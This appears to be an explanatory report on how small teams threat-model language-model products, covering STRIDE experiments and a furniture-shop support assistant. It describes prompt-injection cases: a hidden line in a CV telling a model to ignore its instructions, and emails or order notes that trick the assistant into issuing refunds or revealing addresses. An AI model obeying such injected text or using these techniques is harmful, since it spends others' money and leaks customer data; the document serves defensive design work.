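# Threat modelling of language model products by small teams: how it is done and how well it works

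## What threat modelling is and what a language model changes

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out, from a description of a system, how someone could attack or misuse it, what to do about that, and whether the response is good enough. The people who build the system usually do this together, using a drawing of it, and preferably early, since a sketch is easier to change than a finished product. Much of the method took shape at Microsoft, where Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote "The threats to our products" in 1999. The company later made threat modelling a core part of its attempt to stop shipping insecure software. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) traces that attempt to an email from Bill Gates in January 2002.

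Two decades after that start, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, found that the practice was still ad hoc and depended a lot on the experience of the people taking part. Their evidence came from work with Toreon, a company that specialises in threat modelling. This dependence on experience is a problem for a small application team, which here means two to fifteen people, none of them a full-time security specialist, building a product on a language model they did not train. Yskout and colleagues thought a usable method should scale down to a small system and an enthusiastic "security champion" who may not be an expert, but they proposed this as a requirement for future methods and did not claim that any existing method met it.

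### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who led the design of an early version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, reduced threat modelling to four questions. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he explains why he worded each question as he did and asks people not to paraphrase them.

*What are we working on?* calls for a description of the system, often a diagram. The obvious variant, "What are we building?", is worse in Shostack's view because it drags in the whole system, including parts that someone finished long ago and that would be expensive to reopen. A team that ships every week can at least answer for this week's change. (Yskout and colleagues, listing Shostack's questions, wrote "building" anyway.)

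Teams identify threats by asking *What can go wrong?* Shostack worded the question plainly so that both executives and engineers could answer it, and so that nobody had to decide what counts as a "threat" before starting.

The team can answer *What are we going to do about it?* by adding a control, which is a measure that prevents a threat, limits its damage or detects it. It can also accept the risk, pass it to someone else, or drop the feature. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The team may decide that guarding the pictures costs more than they are worth, and stop collecting them.

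*Did we do a good job?* began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find some threats) but now concerns results, both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, uses "good enough job" instead. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners but points out that "good enough" is hard to define.

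### Describing the product

For example, a team of five might run a support assistant for an online furniture shop. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers and the team's server reaches it over the internet. When a customer writes, the server assembles a long text called the prompt. It contains the team's standing instructions (be polite, never promise a delivery date), passages that a search pulled from the help pages and order notes, the conversation so far, and a description of the tools the model can call, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. The provider runs the model on the prompt and returns text, which may be a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the team's server carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model does not run the tools itself, so every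 refund passes through code that the team wrote.

A data flow diagram shows such a system using four kinds of element, defined in Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*. An external entity is a person or service outside the team's direct control. A process is a task that receives, changes or redirects data. A data store holds data for a short or long time, and a data flow is the movement of data between any of these. In the furniture shop, the customer is an external entity, the server is a process, the order database is a data store, and each message is a data flow.

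The diagram also needs trust boundaries, which are lines where data or requests pass between parties with different rights. These show a team where to look for threats. Data flow diagrams go back to the 1970s, and Shostack + Friends Blog calls trust boundaries the critical later addition. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a call that crosses a boundary often needs authentication (checking who is asking) and authorisation (checking what they are allowed to do), and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted.

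### Finding what can go wrong

The best-known aid for the second question is STRIDE, Microsoft's six categories of threat. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) matches each category with the security property it breaks. The examples below come from the furniture shop.

| Category | Property it breaks | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as someone or something else | A stranger gives another customer's email address to get at an order |
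| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | Someone edits a help page so that the assistant quotes false refund terms |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action, with nobody able to prove otherwise | A customer denies having cancelled an order, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Showing data to someone with no right to it | A reply includes another customer's home address |
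| Denial of service | Availability | Making the service slow or unusable | A script sends long messages until the model budget runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer obtains a refund that only staff can approve |

Microsoft used to ask its teams to brainstorm threats, and Shostack reports that adding some structure worked a lot better. With that structure, an analyst works through the diagram element by element. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes a version in which the analyst considers all six threat categories for each process; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for each data store and data flow; and only spoofing and repudiation for each external entity.

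The furniture shop's team doesn't directly control the hosted model, so the model is an external entity by Microsoft's definition. The walk then raises only two questions about the least predictable part of the product, and neither covers whether a customer can persuade the model to give a refund. A team that draws the model as a process gets all six questions.

Microsoft recommends STRIDE to novices but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker, which Microsoft calls the most important and difficult part of the work. The Threat Modeling Manifesto takes nearly the opposite view, that threat modelling does not depend on a special mindset and that everyone can and should do it. Whether small teams can manage without a specialist depends largely on which view is closer to the truth.

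STRIDE names general types of threat, so a team still has to identify the specific ones. A threat catalogue, which is a prepared list of known threats and often their controls, helps with this. A short catalogue is a checklist. STRIDE's own catalogue is a set of twelve "threat trees", each branching from a general threat down to specific attacks. For language model products, *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) relies on two newer catalogues. One is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which has since been updated (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). The other is MITRE ATLAS, which groups attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim at each stage, from scouting the target to extracting data. Catalogues help beginners most, according to Yskout and colleagues, because experts tend to work from their own knowledge. The same researchers noted that some businesses consider a top-ten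 list a valid replacement for threat modelling.

Larger companies include threat modelling in a secure development lifecycle, a set of security activities for each stage of building software. Microsoft calls its Threat Modeling Tool a core element of its lifecycle and says it designed the tool for people who are not security experts.

### What the language model changes

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. The classic failure to do so is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the contents as a command.

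Prompt injection, in which input text makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, looks like the same bug. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the system will later read it. In the furniture shop, an attacker could put the text in a delivery comment in the order notes.

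Prompt injection differs from SQL injection because a prompt has nothing like a parameterised query. Instructions and data reach the model as one text, and the model simply predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark passages as data, or screen the input for attacks. David C treats all of these as ways to make attacks less likely to succeed, and doubts that the vulnerability will ever be fully fixed. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can always try to misuse. In the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. The potential damage therefore depends heavily on excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. A refund tool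 with no upper limit is an example.

The older threat modelling methods were developed for deterministic software, as Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, because the system usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates, so a single test proves little. Suppose instructions injected into an order note trigger a refund on 2 per cent of tries, and the tries are independent. A developer who tries it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^10), while an attacker who tries it a hundred times has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one refund. Testers therefore need to measure how often an attack succeeds, as well as whether it can. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their goal.

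The provider can also change the language model, so a threat model can become outdated even if the team changes nothing. Pinning a version helps until the provider retires it.

### Who controls what

The provider controls the model's training, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on, the filters built into the service and the timing of new versions. The team controls the instructions, the documents the search can reach, the list of tools and each tool's permissions, the login, the logs, and what its own code does with the model's output. The provider may also let customers configure some of its controls, as Microsoft notes in its account of shared responsibility for AI.

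The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, divides responsibility in an example where a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating customers' systems from one another. The application developer is responsible for validating input and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may see and handling the incident. In a five-person company, the application developer and the deploying organisation are the same people.

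Such a scheme settles who is accountable for a failure, which is useful after an attack. It helps the team less beforehand because, if David C is right, the provider is accountable for a weakness it cannot remove. The team can only add protections around the model. GTKlondike, a security consultant, took this view early in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, which advises treating all model output as untrusted and enforcing access rights at the data, since the model has no mechanism for authorisation.

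### What doing it effectively means

Researchers score a team's list of threats on precision, the share of the listed threats that are valid, and recall, the share of all applicable threats that the team found.

precision = valid threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = valid threats reported ÷ all applicable threats

In the experiment by Scandariato and colleagues, one team of four students examined part of a newspaper publishing system and reported 21 threats. Eighteen were valid, a precision of 86 per cent. The team missed another 44, so its recall was 18/62, or 29 per cent. Someone reading only the team's list could not have known that more than two thirds of the threats were missing. The researchers knew because two experts had first worked out which threats in the catalogue applied, and a small team has no such list to check against.

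Recall also counts every threat alike, so missing a trivial one lowers it as much as missing the unlimited refund. A team works effectively if it finds the threats that matter with the time and money it has, and leaves the product measurably safer. People disagree about which threats matter. Practitioners put prompt injection first on OWASP's 2026 list, yet a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams already work hard to prevent it. That is plausible, but incidents would also be rare if attackers had not yet bothered to try it.

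The time threat modelling takes varies widely with who does it. Microsoft suggests reserving at least two hours for a session. Experts spent about 69 hours on each of the twenty Toreon projects that Yskout and colleagues sampled, which a team of five could hardly spare for every new feature.

Threat modelling makes a product safer only if someone acts on the threats it lists. A team that cannot compare its product before and after those changes can only rely on its own impression of whether they helped. Attack success rates can supply part of that comparison. Yskout and colleagues were still asking for a validated metric for the quality of threat models in 2020, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues found no agreed benchmark in 2025.

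## What threat modelling achieves in ordinary software

The student team that found 18 valid threats and missed 44 was one of ten in the study by Scandariato and colleagues, and it did slightly better than most. Before that study, nobody had published figures on how many threats people find with STRIDE, although Microsoft used the technique on all of its products. A few measurements have followed. Most of the subjects were students, but that matters less here than usual because a developer who has never done threat modelling is probably more like a computer science student than a security consultant.

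### Ten teams and a newspaper

Over three academic years, Scandariato and colleagues gave 57 master's students the newspaper publishing system to analyse. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams worked from about 50 pages of documentation. The design had no login, no logging and no encryption. The students had attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had received.

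Each team chose a part of the system, drew a diagram of it, worked through the diagram with STRIDE and the threat trees, and wrote up every threat as a structured account of how an attacker would carry it out. The teams had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home.

The average team spent 25.1 person-hours on the task, or about six hours per member, split evenly between finding threats and writing them up. The teams produced 1.8 valid threats an hour counting only the time spent finding them, and 0.9 an hour including the writing. Average precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.36.

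Recall varied widely around these averages. Team 9 found 53 valid threats, missed 2 and reported 15 wrong ones, a recall of 96 per cent. Team 10 found 8, missed 52 and reported 7 wrong ones, a recall of 13 per cent. Both teams had the same kind of training and the same catalogue. Team 9 had five members to team 10's four and a slightly smaller diagram, but these differences seem very unlikely to explain the gap. Without team 9, average recall falls to 29 per cent, and the median across all ten teams was about a quarter. A team new to threat modelling is more likely to have a recall near a quarter than near 96 per cent.

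In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access control to the design before analysing it. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 in the earlier years, and the work took 73.75 hours. They found 0.5 valid threats an hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. With only four teams and one expert marking their reports, this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that a larger and more finished design is easier to analyse.

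The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, which allows a rough comparison with doing no threat modelling. Beforehand, all of them neglected authentication, even though the assignment explicitly asked for it, and assumed that customers would have logged in somehow. Afterwards they asked for credentials that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins, and they considered how customers could tell the real system from a fake. This is weak evidence, because the students might have improved anyway on a second look at the same system. Still, the recall of 31 per cent is measured against a perfect list, when the realistic alternative for many small teams is having no list.

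### Why the teams were mostly right and still missed so much

Beginners do better on precision than on recall, probably because a teammate can object to a wrong threat but not to one that nobody wrote down. The threat trees also help with precision, since the team starts from a known attack and only has to decide whether it applies.

The students made most of their mistakes where that decision was hard. In the repudiation category they reported as many wrong threats as valid ones. Some of the wrong ones were too vague to assess, and others came from misreading the assumptions about the system. The threats they missed were concentrated in information disclosure and denial of service, whose threat trees have 16 and 20 end points. In denial of service they missed almost three times as many threats as they found. The researchers looked for threats that everybody forgot and found none. They had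 the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams.

The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and they still had no accurate idea of how much they had missed when the researchers discussed the results with them at the final exams. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (rank correlation 0.81), perhaps because they had a better sense of how much there was to find.

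More hours did not bring more threats: the number of valid threats a team found had no measurable link with the time it spent, or with the size of its diagram. This is probably due in part to a shortcut that Microsoft's documentation calls reduction, which every team used. Once a team had described eavesdropping on one data flow, it did not repeat the threat for the other flows. The length of its list therefore depended on how many different kinds of threat it thought of. An extra hour helps only if the team spends it on a branch of the tree that it has not considered, and a team that believes it has covered everything has no reason to go there. (It is also possible that a modest effect of time exists, and that ten teams reporting their own hours were too few to reveal it.)

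The method also does not tell a team when to stop. Tuma and two colleagues reviewed 26 threat analysis techniques and found that they lack a clear definition of when the analysis is finished. The review is part of Tuma (2021), *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*. Without reduction, a team could in principle stop after checking every element for every type of threat. But Scandariato and colleagues counted an average of 214 applicable threats per diagram this way. At the rate they had measured, a single analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

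The recall figure is also an imperfect measure of security. The experts took their answer key from the threat trees, without attacking the system or collecting real incidents, and counted an end point as missed if a team gave no example of it. A missed end point can be harmless, because one control often defeats several threats. For example, a team that encrypts a connection to stop eavesdropping also makes it much harder to alter messages on the way, whether or not it listed that threat. An attack that appears nowhere in the trees cannot count as missed, so a team could in theory score 100 per cent and still have a system vulnerable to that attack.

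### Element by element, or in pairs

In STRIDE per element, the analyst examines each element of the diagram on its own, as those students did. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst takes two elements and the data flow between them, such as a sensor sending a reading to a gateway, and asks what could go wrong in that exchange. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment on the two variants. In it, 110 master's students, most of whom rated their security expertise as limited or worse, analysed a home monitoring system in which sensors report to a gateway and a cloud service alerts the owner. The students had four hours of lectures and a four-hour lab. Fourteen teams were randomly assigned to STRIDE per element and 13 to STRIDE per interaction.

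The average per-element team found 14.3 valid threats, reported 14.2 wrong ones and missed 8.8, according to Tuma. The average per-interaction team found 11.6, reported 15 wrong ones and missed 11.8. Precision was 0.60 for both. The per-element teams found 4.35 valid threats an hour against 3.27, but that difference could easily be chance. Only the difference in recall, 0.62 against 0.49, was statistically significant. Tuma suggests that the per-interaction reference material may be harder to navigate, and that those teams' larger diagrams may have held them back. About 30 per cent of the threats the students reported were duplicates.

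Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students. After watching training videos, the students did the task in a two-hour class, nearly all in pairs. This time the per-interaction teams did slightly better, with 3.57 valid threats an hour against 2.5 and a precision of 0.43 against 0.40. Neither difference was significant.

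Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, meaning within half a threat an hour and five percentage points of precision of each other, and could not show that they were. They did not count missed threats, so nobody has checked the higher recall that the per-element teams had in 2018. A small team can reasonably use whichever variant it finds easier to follow. If it finds neither easier, per element is slightly preferable.

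The table compares the experiments. Scandariato and colleagues recorded person-hours, while the two later experiments appear to have timed whole teams, so the table divides the later rates by the average team size. The newspaper rates leave out write-up time.

| Experiment | Teams | Valid threats per person-hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper system, years 1 and 2 | 10 teams of 3 to 5 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
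| Newspaper system, year 3 | 4 teams of 4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Home monitoring, per element | 14 teams of about 4 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Home monitoring, per interaction | 13 teams of about 4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Replication, per element | 12 teams, mostly pairs | 1.3 | 0.40 | not measured |
| Replication, per interaction | 10 teams, mostly pairs | 1.8 | 0.43 | not measured |

People find valid threats at a fairly steady rate of roughly one per person-hour. Precision varies much more, partly because of how the threats were marked. In the home monitoring experiment, a threat counted as valid only if it was in the right place in the diagram and under the right category. In the replication, any threat without a written description counted as wrong. One pair there recorded 63 wrong threats and 7 valid ones, and two pairs found no valid threats.

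Recall depends even more on who writes the list of threats that teams are scored against. The experts listed about 60 threats per team for the newspaper system and about 23 for home monitoring. The per-element teams in the home monitoring experiment found fewer valid threats than the newspaper teams (14 against 21), but their recall was much higher because the list was shorter. The newspaper study's wide gap between high precision and low recall disappears in the home monitoring study, though even the best group in the table missed 38 per cent of the threats on its list.

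### Looking for the important threats first

All of these scores treat threats as equally important. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues instead looked at how many high-priority threats people found. They compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first identifies the valuable assets and then follows them through the system in realistic scenarios. They recruited 15 practitioners from two automotive organisations. In each organisation, two teams analysed the same system, one with each technique.

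Both techniques yielded the same number of threats in the same time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. With one team per technique in each organisation, a single strong participant could have produced much of that difference. Still, the idea is easy to adopt, and a team that is going to miss a third or more of the threats anyway may as well start where a miss would do the most harm. The furniture shop would follow the refund money through the system before examining the help pages.

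### Two hours in New York

None of these experiments shows whether anyone became safer. The best evidence on that comes from *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues. In 2017 they introduced threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks and had not used threat modelling before. Twenty-five of its 67 staff completed the study.

They learned a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. Each person writes down the objective of their work, lists the assets that support it, and picks the asset all the others depend on. They then work out what that asset does and what it needs to do that, how each of those needs could fail, and who could exploit the failure. Finally, they make a defence plan. Participants had a one-hour class, with scenarios that included the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, and then a one-hour individual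 session to apply the method to their own job. The analysis took them 37 minutes on average.

Two senior leaders at Cyber Command judged that 24 of the 25 plans would probably address the threats participants had identified, though only 16 had enough detail to act on straight away. The plans contained 147 measures, of which participants said 33 per cent were new and 31 per cent improved on something that already existed. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily routine, and 21 had put at least one of their own measures in place.

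After 120 days Stevens and colleagues went through the logs for three of the changes:

- Technicians had installed 1,331 new monitoring sensors on computers in parts of the network where Cyber Command had little visibility. These detected 541 intrusion attempts, which the organisation dealt with. Its vendor rated 59 of them as critical.
- Cyber Command had introduced multi-factor login, which demands a second proof of identity besides the password, for 80 accounts. Attackers abroad tried to take over seven privileged accounts. The second step stopped them at five, and a lockout after failed passwords stopped them at the other two.
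- On one participant's suggestion, the city invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for 24 hours. They found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public server, which Cyber Command then fixed.

No other study in this area connects a short training session to attacks that failed, and the multi-factor result is especially convincing because five accounts had a barrier that had not existed a few months earlier. But the study had no control group, so it is much harder to say how much of this is due to threat modelling. Any two-hour session in which experienced staff could say what worried them might have led to the same sensors and login step, if managers had acted on the answers. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures were straightforward, but reply that the organisation had been following government standards and best practice and still had not taken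 them. That is a good reply to the view that the exercise was worthless, but it does not show that the method itself mattered.

The figure of 541 also partly reflects how many attacks reach a large city. The lead engineer for the sensors thought all of these attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but that is a judgement about events that never happened. Nobody had a complete list of the threats to New York's networks, so the study cannot show what the participants overlooked.

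A small application team differs from Cyber Command in important ways. The New York staff averaged 14.7 years of experience in IT and security, and most were security engineers, analysts or network administrators. They were defending an existing network with a method built for organisations, while the students were looking for flaws in a design. The staff also volunteered, so the keenest may have been overrepresented. Within this group, however, experience and education made no significant difference to how accurate the leaders judged the results to be, and one administrative employee with no technical role used the method to spot overly broad permissions on a wiki and a shared drive. Small teams also have the advantage that the people who write the plan can usually carry it out.

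### What should hold for other products

Some of these findings are about people, so there is little reason to expect them to change with the type of software. Beginners did not know how much they had missed, and this is likely to be just as true for a new kind of product, or worse, since there are fewer known examples to remind them. Teams with the same training produced very different lists, so one team's list is a poor guide to what another would have found. The time taken, about an hour per person for each valid threat, is probably a minimum, since these students had prepared documentation and a catalogue to hand. In New York, a structured session led people to take sensible measures that they had put off, and this benefit does not seem to need any particular method or catalogue.

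The students with a precision of 0.81 were deciding whether attacks from a published list applied to a familiar kind of system. Without such a list, they would also have had to think up the attacks.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, show what can happen when the list is out of date. They counted how many known vulnerabilities a threat model anticipated in two applications that developers had deliberately made insecure for training. This avoids the problem with catalogue-based recall, because every known vulnerability is a real flaw in the system. They gave a diagram of each application to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates threats from a fixed library. Its threats covered 4 of 7 vulnerabilities in a cloud application and 35 of 63 in a banking application.

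Ten of the banking application's 63 vulnerabilities are in its AI customer support feature, and the tool's threats covered none of them. They covered 66 per cent of the other 53. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model and newer catalogues, covered all 10 in its best configurations. The researchers tested the tools without a person adding ideas and did not penalise irrelevant threats, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the students' scores. But the zero is what one would expect if results depend on the catalogue. A team that relied on the same library for the furniture shop's assistant might cover the login and the order database reasonably well but get no help with the new part of the product.

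The diagram can limit the search in a similar way. The newspaper teams had drawn theirs correctly, so their misses must have come later, but a correct diagram can still leave out things that attackers use. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard notation to cover connected devices, adding symbols for sensors, motors, and interfaces such as USB and Wi-Fi. Twelve students analysed a wearable health monitor with the extended notation and 14 with the ordinary one. Liebl and colleagues concluded that the additions bring numerous further attack scenarios to light. The number of scenarios each group identified is a weaker measure than recall, but the likely explanation is that people look for threats to what the diagram shows, which would apply to any product.

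## Drawing the product

The health monitor experiment suggests that people mostly look for threats to what a diagram shows. If so, what a team chooses to draw affects which threats it finds. The furniture shop's assistant, which customers email, is small enough to draw in full.

The diagram has three external entities: the customer, the employee who writes the help articles, and the model provider. The three processes all run on the team's server. The assistant receives the email, assembles the prompt, sends it to the provider and acts on what comes back. The tool runner looks things up and issues refunds at the assistant's request. The article editor is the web page where the employee writes. The three data stores are the order database, the help articles and the log.

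The team treats the model's behaviour as part of the assistant here because the team's own code carries it out. They therefore ask all six STRIDE questions about it, but still draw the provider as a separate company that receives the shop's data.

| Flow | From | To | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Assistant | Email |
| 2 | Assistant | Customer | Reply |
| 3 | Assistant | Model provider | Prompt |
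| 4 | Model provider | Assistant | Answer or tool request |
| 5 | Assistant | Tool runner | Tool request |
| 6 | Tool runner | Assistant | Result |
| 7 | Order database | Tool runner | Order details and notes |
| 8 | Tool runner | Order database | Refund and the reason for it |
| 9 | Help articles | Tool runner | Passages that match a search |
| 10 | Assistant | Log | Copy of the conversation |
| 11 | Employee | Article editor | New or changed article |
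| 12 | Article editor | Help articles | Saved article |

Trust boundaries separate the server from the customer, from the employee's computer and from the provider. Flows 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11 each cross a boundary, and the other seven stay on the server.

NoComplexity's *STRIDE Threat Model* gives rules of thumb for checking such a drawing. Only processes should read or write data stores, and every store should have at least one flow in and one flow out. The log breaks the second rule, because flow 10 goes in and nothing comes out. The drawing is accurate here, and the problem is that nobody at the shop reads the log.

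### Counting what to consider

STRIDE per element turns the diagram into a list of pairs, each made of one element and one category of threat, such as tampering with the order database.

| Element type | Number | Categories for each | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 3 | 2 (spoofing, repudiation) | 6 |
| Process | 3 | 6 (all) | 18 |
| Data store | 3 | 3 (tampering, information disclosure, denial of service) | 9 |
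| Data flow | 12 | 3 (tampering, information disclosure, denial of service) | 36 |
| Total | 21 | | 69 |

The total is 70 if the team also applies repudiation to a store that holds a log, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* does, because someone who can interfere with the log can deny what they did. More than half of the pairs come from data flows, so the count grows quickly with the number of connections. The diagram of a German firm's email-processing product in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has 46 elements and, counted the same way, 166 pairs.

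Each pair can contain several threats. In the newspaper study by Scandariato and colleagues, the average diagram had about 47 pairs and 214 applicable threats, about 4.6 per pair. At that ratio the furniture shop would have about 320 threats, and one person finding 1.8 an hour would need 22 working days to list them. The newspaper system had no login or encryption, so a product with both should have fewer threats, but even a third of 22 days is more than a working week for one person.

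All the newspaper teams used reduction, which shortens the list by treating similar elements as one. The furniture shop could group its flows by where they run: emails to and from the customer (1 and 2), traffic with the provider (3 and 4), the employee's edits (11), and everything inside the server (the other seven). That leaves 12 pairs for flows instead of 36. Treating the three stores as one leaves 3 pairs instead of 9. Together, these groupings reduce the total from 69 to 39.

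This grouping meets NoComplexity's condition that merged elements should lie within a single trust boundary, but it hides the product's most damaging threat. The team considers tampering with traffic inside the server only once and decides that no outsider can reach that traffic. That conclusion holds for the copy of the conversation sent to the log but not for the tool request in flow 5, because a customer who cannot alter the request in transit may still be able to control what it contains by writing the right email.

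The stores do not belong together either. Someone who changes an order can obtain money, someone who changes a help article changes what the model reads in many later conversations, and someone who changes the log can hide what they did. If the team keeps the three stores separate and takes flows 5 and 8, which carry the refund, out of the group, it has 51 pairs, still about a quarter fewer than 69. Before merging two elements, it helps to check whether the same people could interfere with both and whether the damage would be similar.

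### The boundary inside the prompt

Suppose a customer who is satisfied with his sofa emails the shop to say that a manager has approved a full refund and that the assistant must now issue it. The email arrives in flow 1. The assistant puts it into the prompt with the team's standing instructions and sends the prompt to the provider in flow 3. The model returns a request to issue the refund in flow 4, the assistant passes the request to the tool runner in flow 5, and the tool runner enters the refund in flow 8.

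The threat belongs under elevation of privilege for the assistant. The tool runner received a real request from the real assistant, which has the right to issue refunds, and nobody impersonated anyone or altered a message in any of these flows. The pair of assistant and elevation of privilege is among the 69, but when the team reaches it, nothing in the diagram suggests that an email could be the cause, because the assistant looks just like the article editor.

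The two processes are very different, though. The article editor's code determines what it does, and it only saves the employee's text, so unless there is a bug, no article will make it issue a refund. What the assistant does depends partly on the text in its prompt, so everyone who wrote any of that text has some influence over it. A trust boundary therefore runs between the team's instructions and the customer's email, inside a single piece of text. Drawing the assistant in more detail, for example as one process that assembles the prompt and another that reads the answer, does not solve this, because the instructions and the email still reach the model as one text.

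Sion, Yskout and colleagues made a general version of this complaint about data flow diagrams in *Security Threat Modeling* (2020). The notation cannot distinguish data that a system treats as data from data that it treats as code, and their example was a database query in a hospital system. They also found people using trust boundaries for three different things: levels of privilege, assumptions about where the attacker is, and which machines sit together. The furniture shop's boundaries mostly show which machines sit together, which is why flow 5 does not cross one.

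Sion and colleagues argue from an example in their position paper, so they do not show how many threats teams miss because of these gaps. They warn that information missing from the diagram may exist only in the heads of the people who were in the room, and that people forget it. They propose a richer language made for threat modelling, and accept that it would be harder to adopt. Faily, Scandariato, Shostack and colleagues (2020) also worry, in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, that enriching the diagrams endangers the simplicity that makes people willing to use them. A team of five is more likely to add a few notes to a familiar drawing than to learn a new notation.

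### Three notes beside the model

Next to any process that includes a model, the team can write down three things:

1. Who can write text that reaches the model?
2. What can the model do?
3. Where does its output go?

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to language model systems, singles out two design choices that correspond to the first two notes: where the prompt's input comes from and what resources the system can access. No experiment has tested these three notes, so the case for them rests on the argument above.

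To answer the first question, the team takes a real prompt and works out who could have written each passage. The team wrote the standing instructions. Anyone with an email address can write the email, which may also quote messages from people the customer has never met. Employees write the help articles, but so could anyone who got hold of an employee's password. The order notes include delivery comments, which anyone who places an order can write. Those comments enter the order database through the shop's checkout, which is missing from the diagram. Asking who wrote each passage reveals this omission, which the team could not have found by studying the 12 flows.

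The answer to the second question is whatever the tool runner will accept. The standing instructions may tell the model to refund only damaged goods, but that line does not belong in this note, because an attacker's text competes with it inside the prompt. In the furniture shop, the model can read any customer's order, search the help articles, send a reply to whoever wrote in, and enter a refund of any size on any order. (Choosing a limit is a matter for the third of Shostack's questions.)

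The model's output goes to the customer's inbox, the tool runner, the log and, less obviously, later prompts. In the inbox, a malicious link would look like the shop's own. If an employee opens the log in a viewer that displays text as a web page, the output could run as code in that employee's browser. Output reaches later prompts because the tool runner saves the model's reason for each refund, and flow 7 brings that reason back into a prompt. An attacker who gets the model to write a suitable reason can therefore influence another conversation long after the original email.

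The team then reads the three notes together. Strangers can write to the model, the model can spend money and read other people's orders, and its answers go back to the strangers. From this, the team can identify at least two threats without a catalogue. A customer could talk the assistant into giving a refund or revealing someone else's address. The team can also add a boundary across flow 5 and treat each tool request as if the customer had sent it directly, because the customer may in effect have done so.

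### Parts that go missing

The notes only help with processes that are in the drawing, and some parts of a language model product are easy to leave out. One is the provider, because a developer calls the model with a line or two of code and it feels like part of the server. Without the provider and its two flows, the furniture shop's threat model has 8 fewer pairs. One of the missing pairs is information disclosure in flow 3, which would have led the team to notice that every prompt sends customers' addresses and order histories to another company.

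Teams may also leave retrieved documents out of the diagram because they think of them as content rather than as input to the model. If the help articles are missing, so is everything that leads to them: the store, the article editor, the employee and flows 9, 11 and 12. The diagram then loses 20 of the 69 pairs, and the team doesn't discuss who may edit an article that the model will read.

Logs are even less visible because they are a by-product of running the software. Leaving out the log and flow 10 removes only 6 pairs, but the log holds a copy of every email and reply, so it is one of the most valuable things an attacker could steal from the shop.

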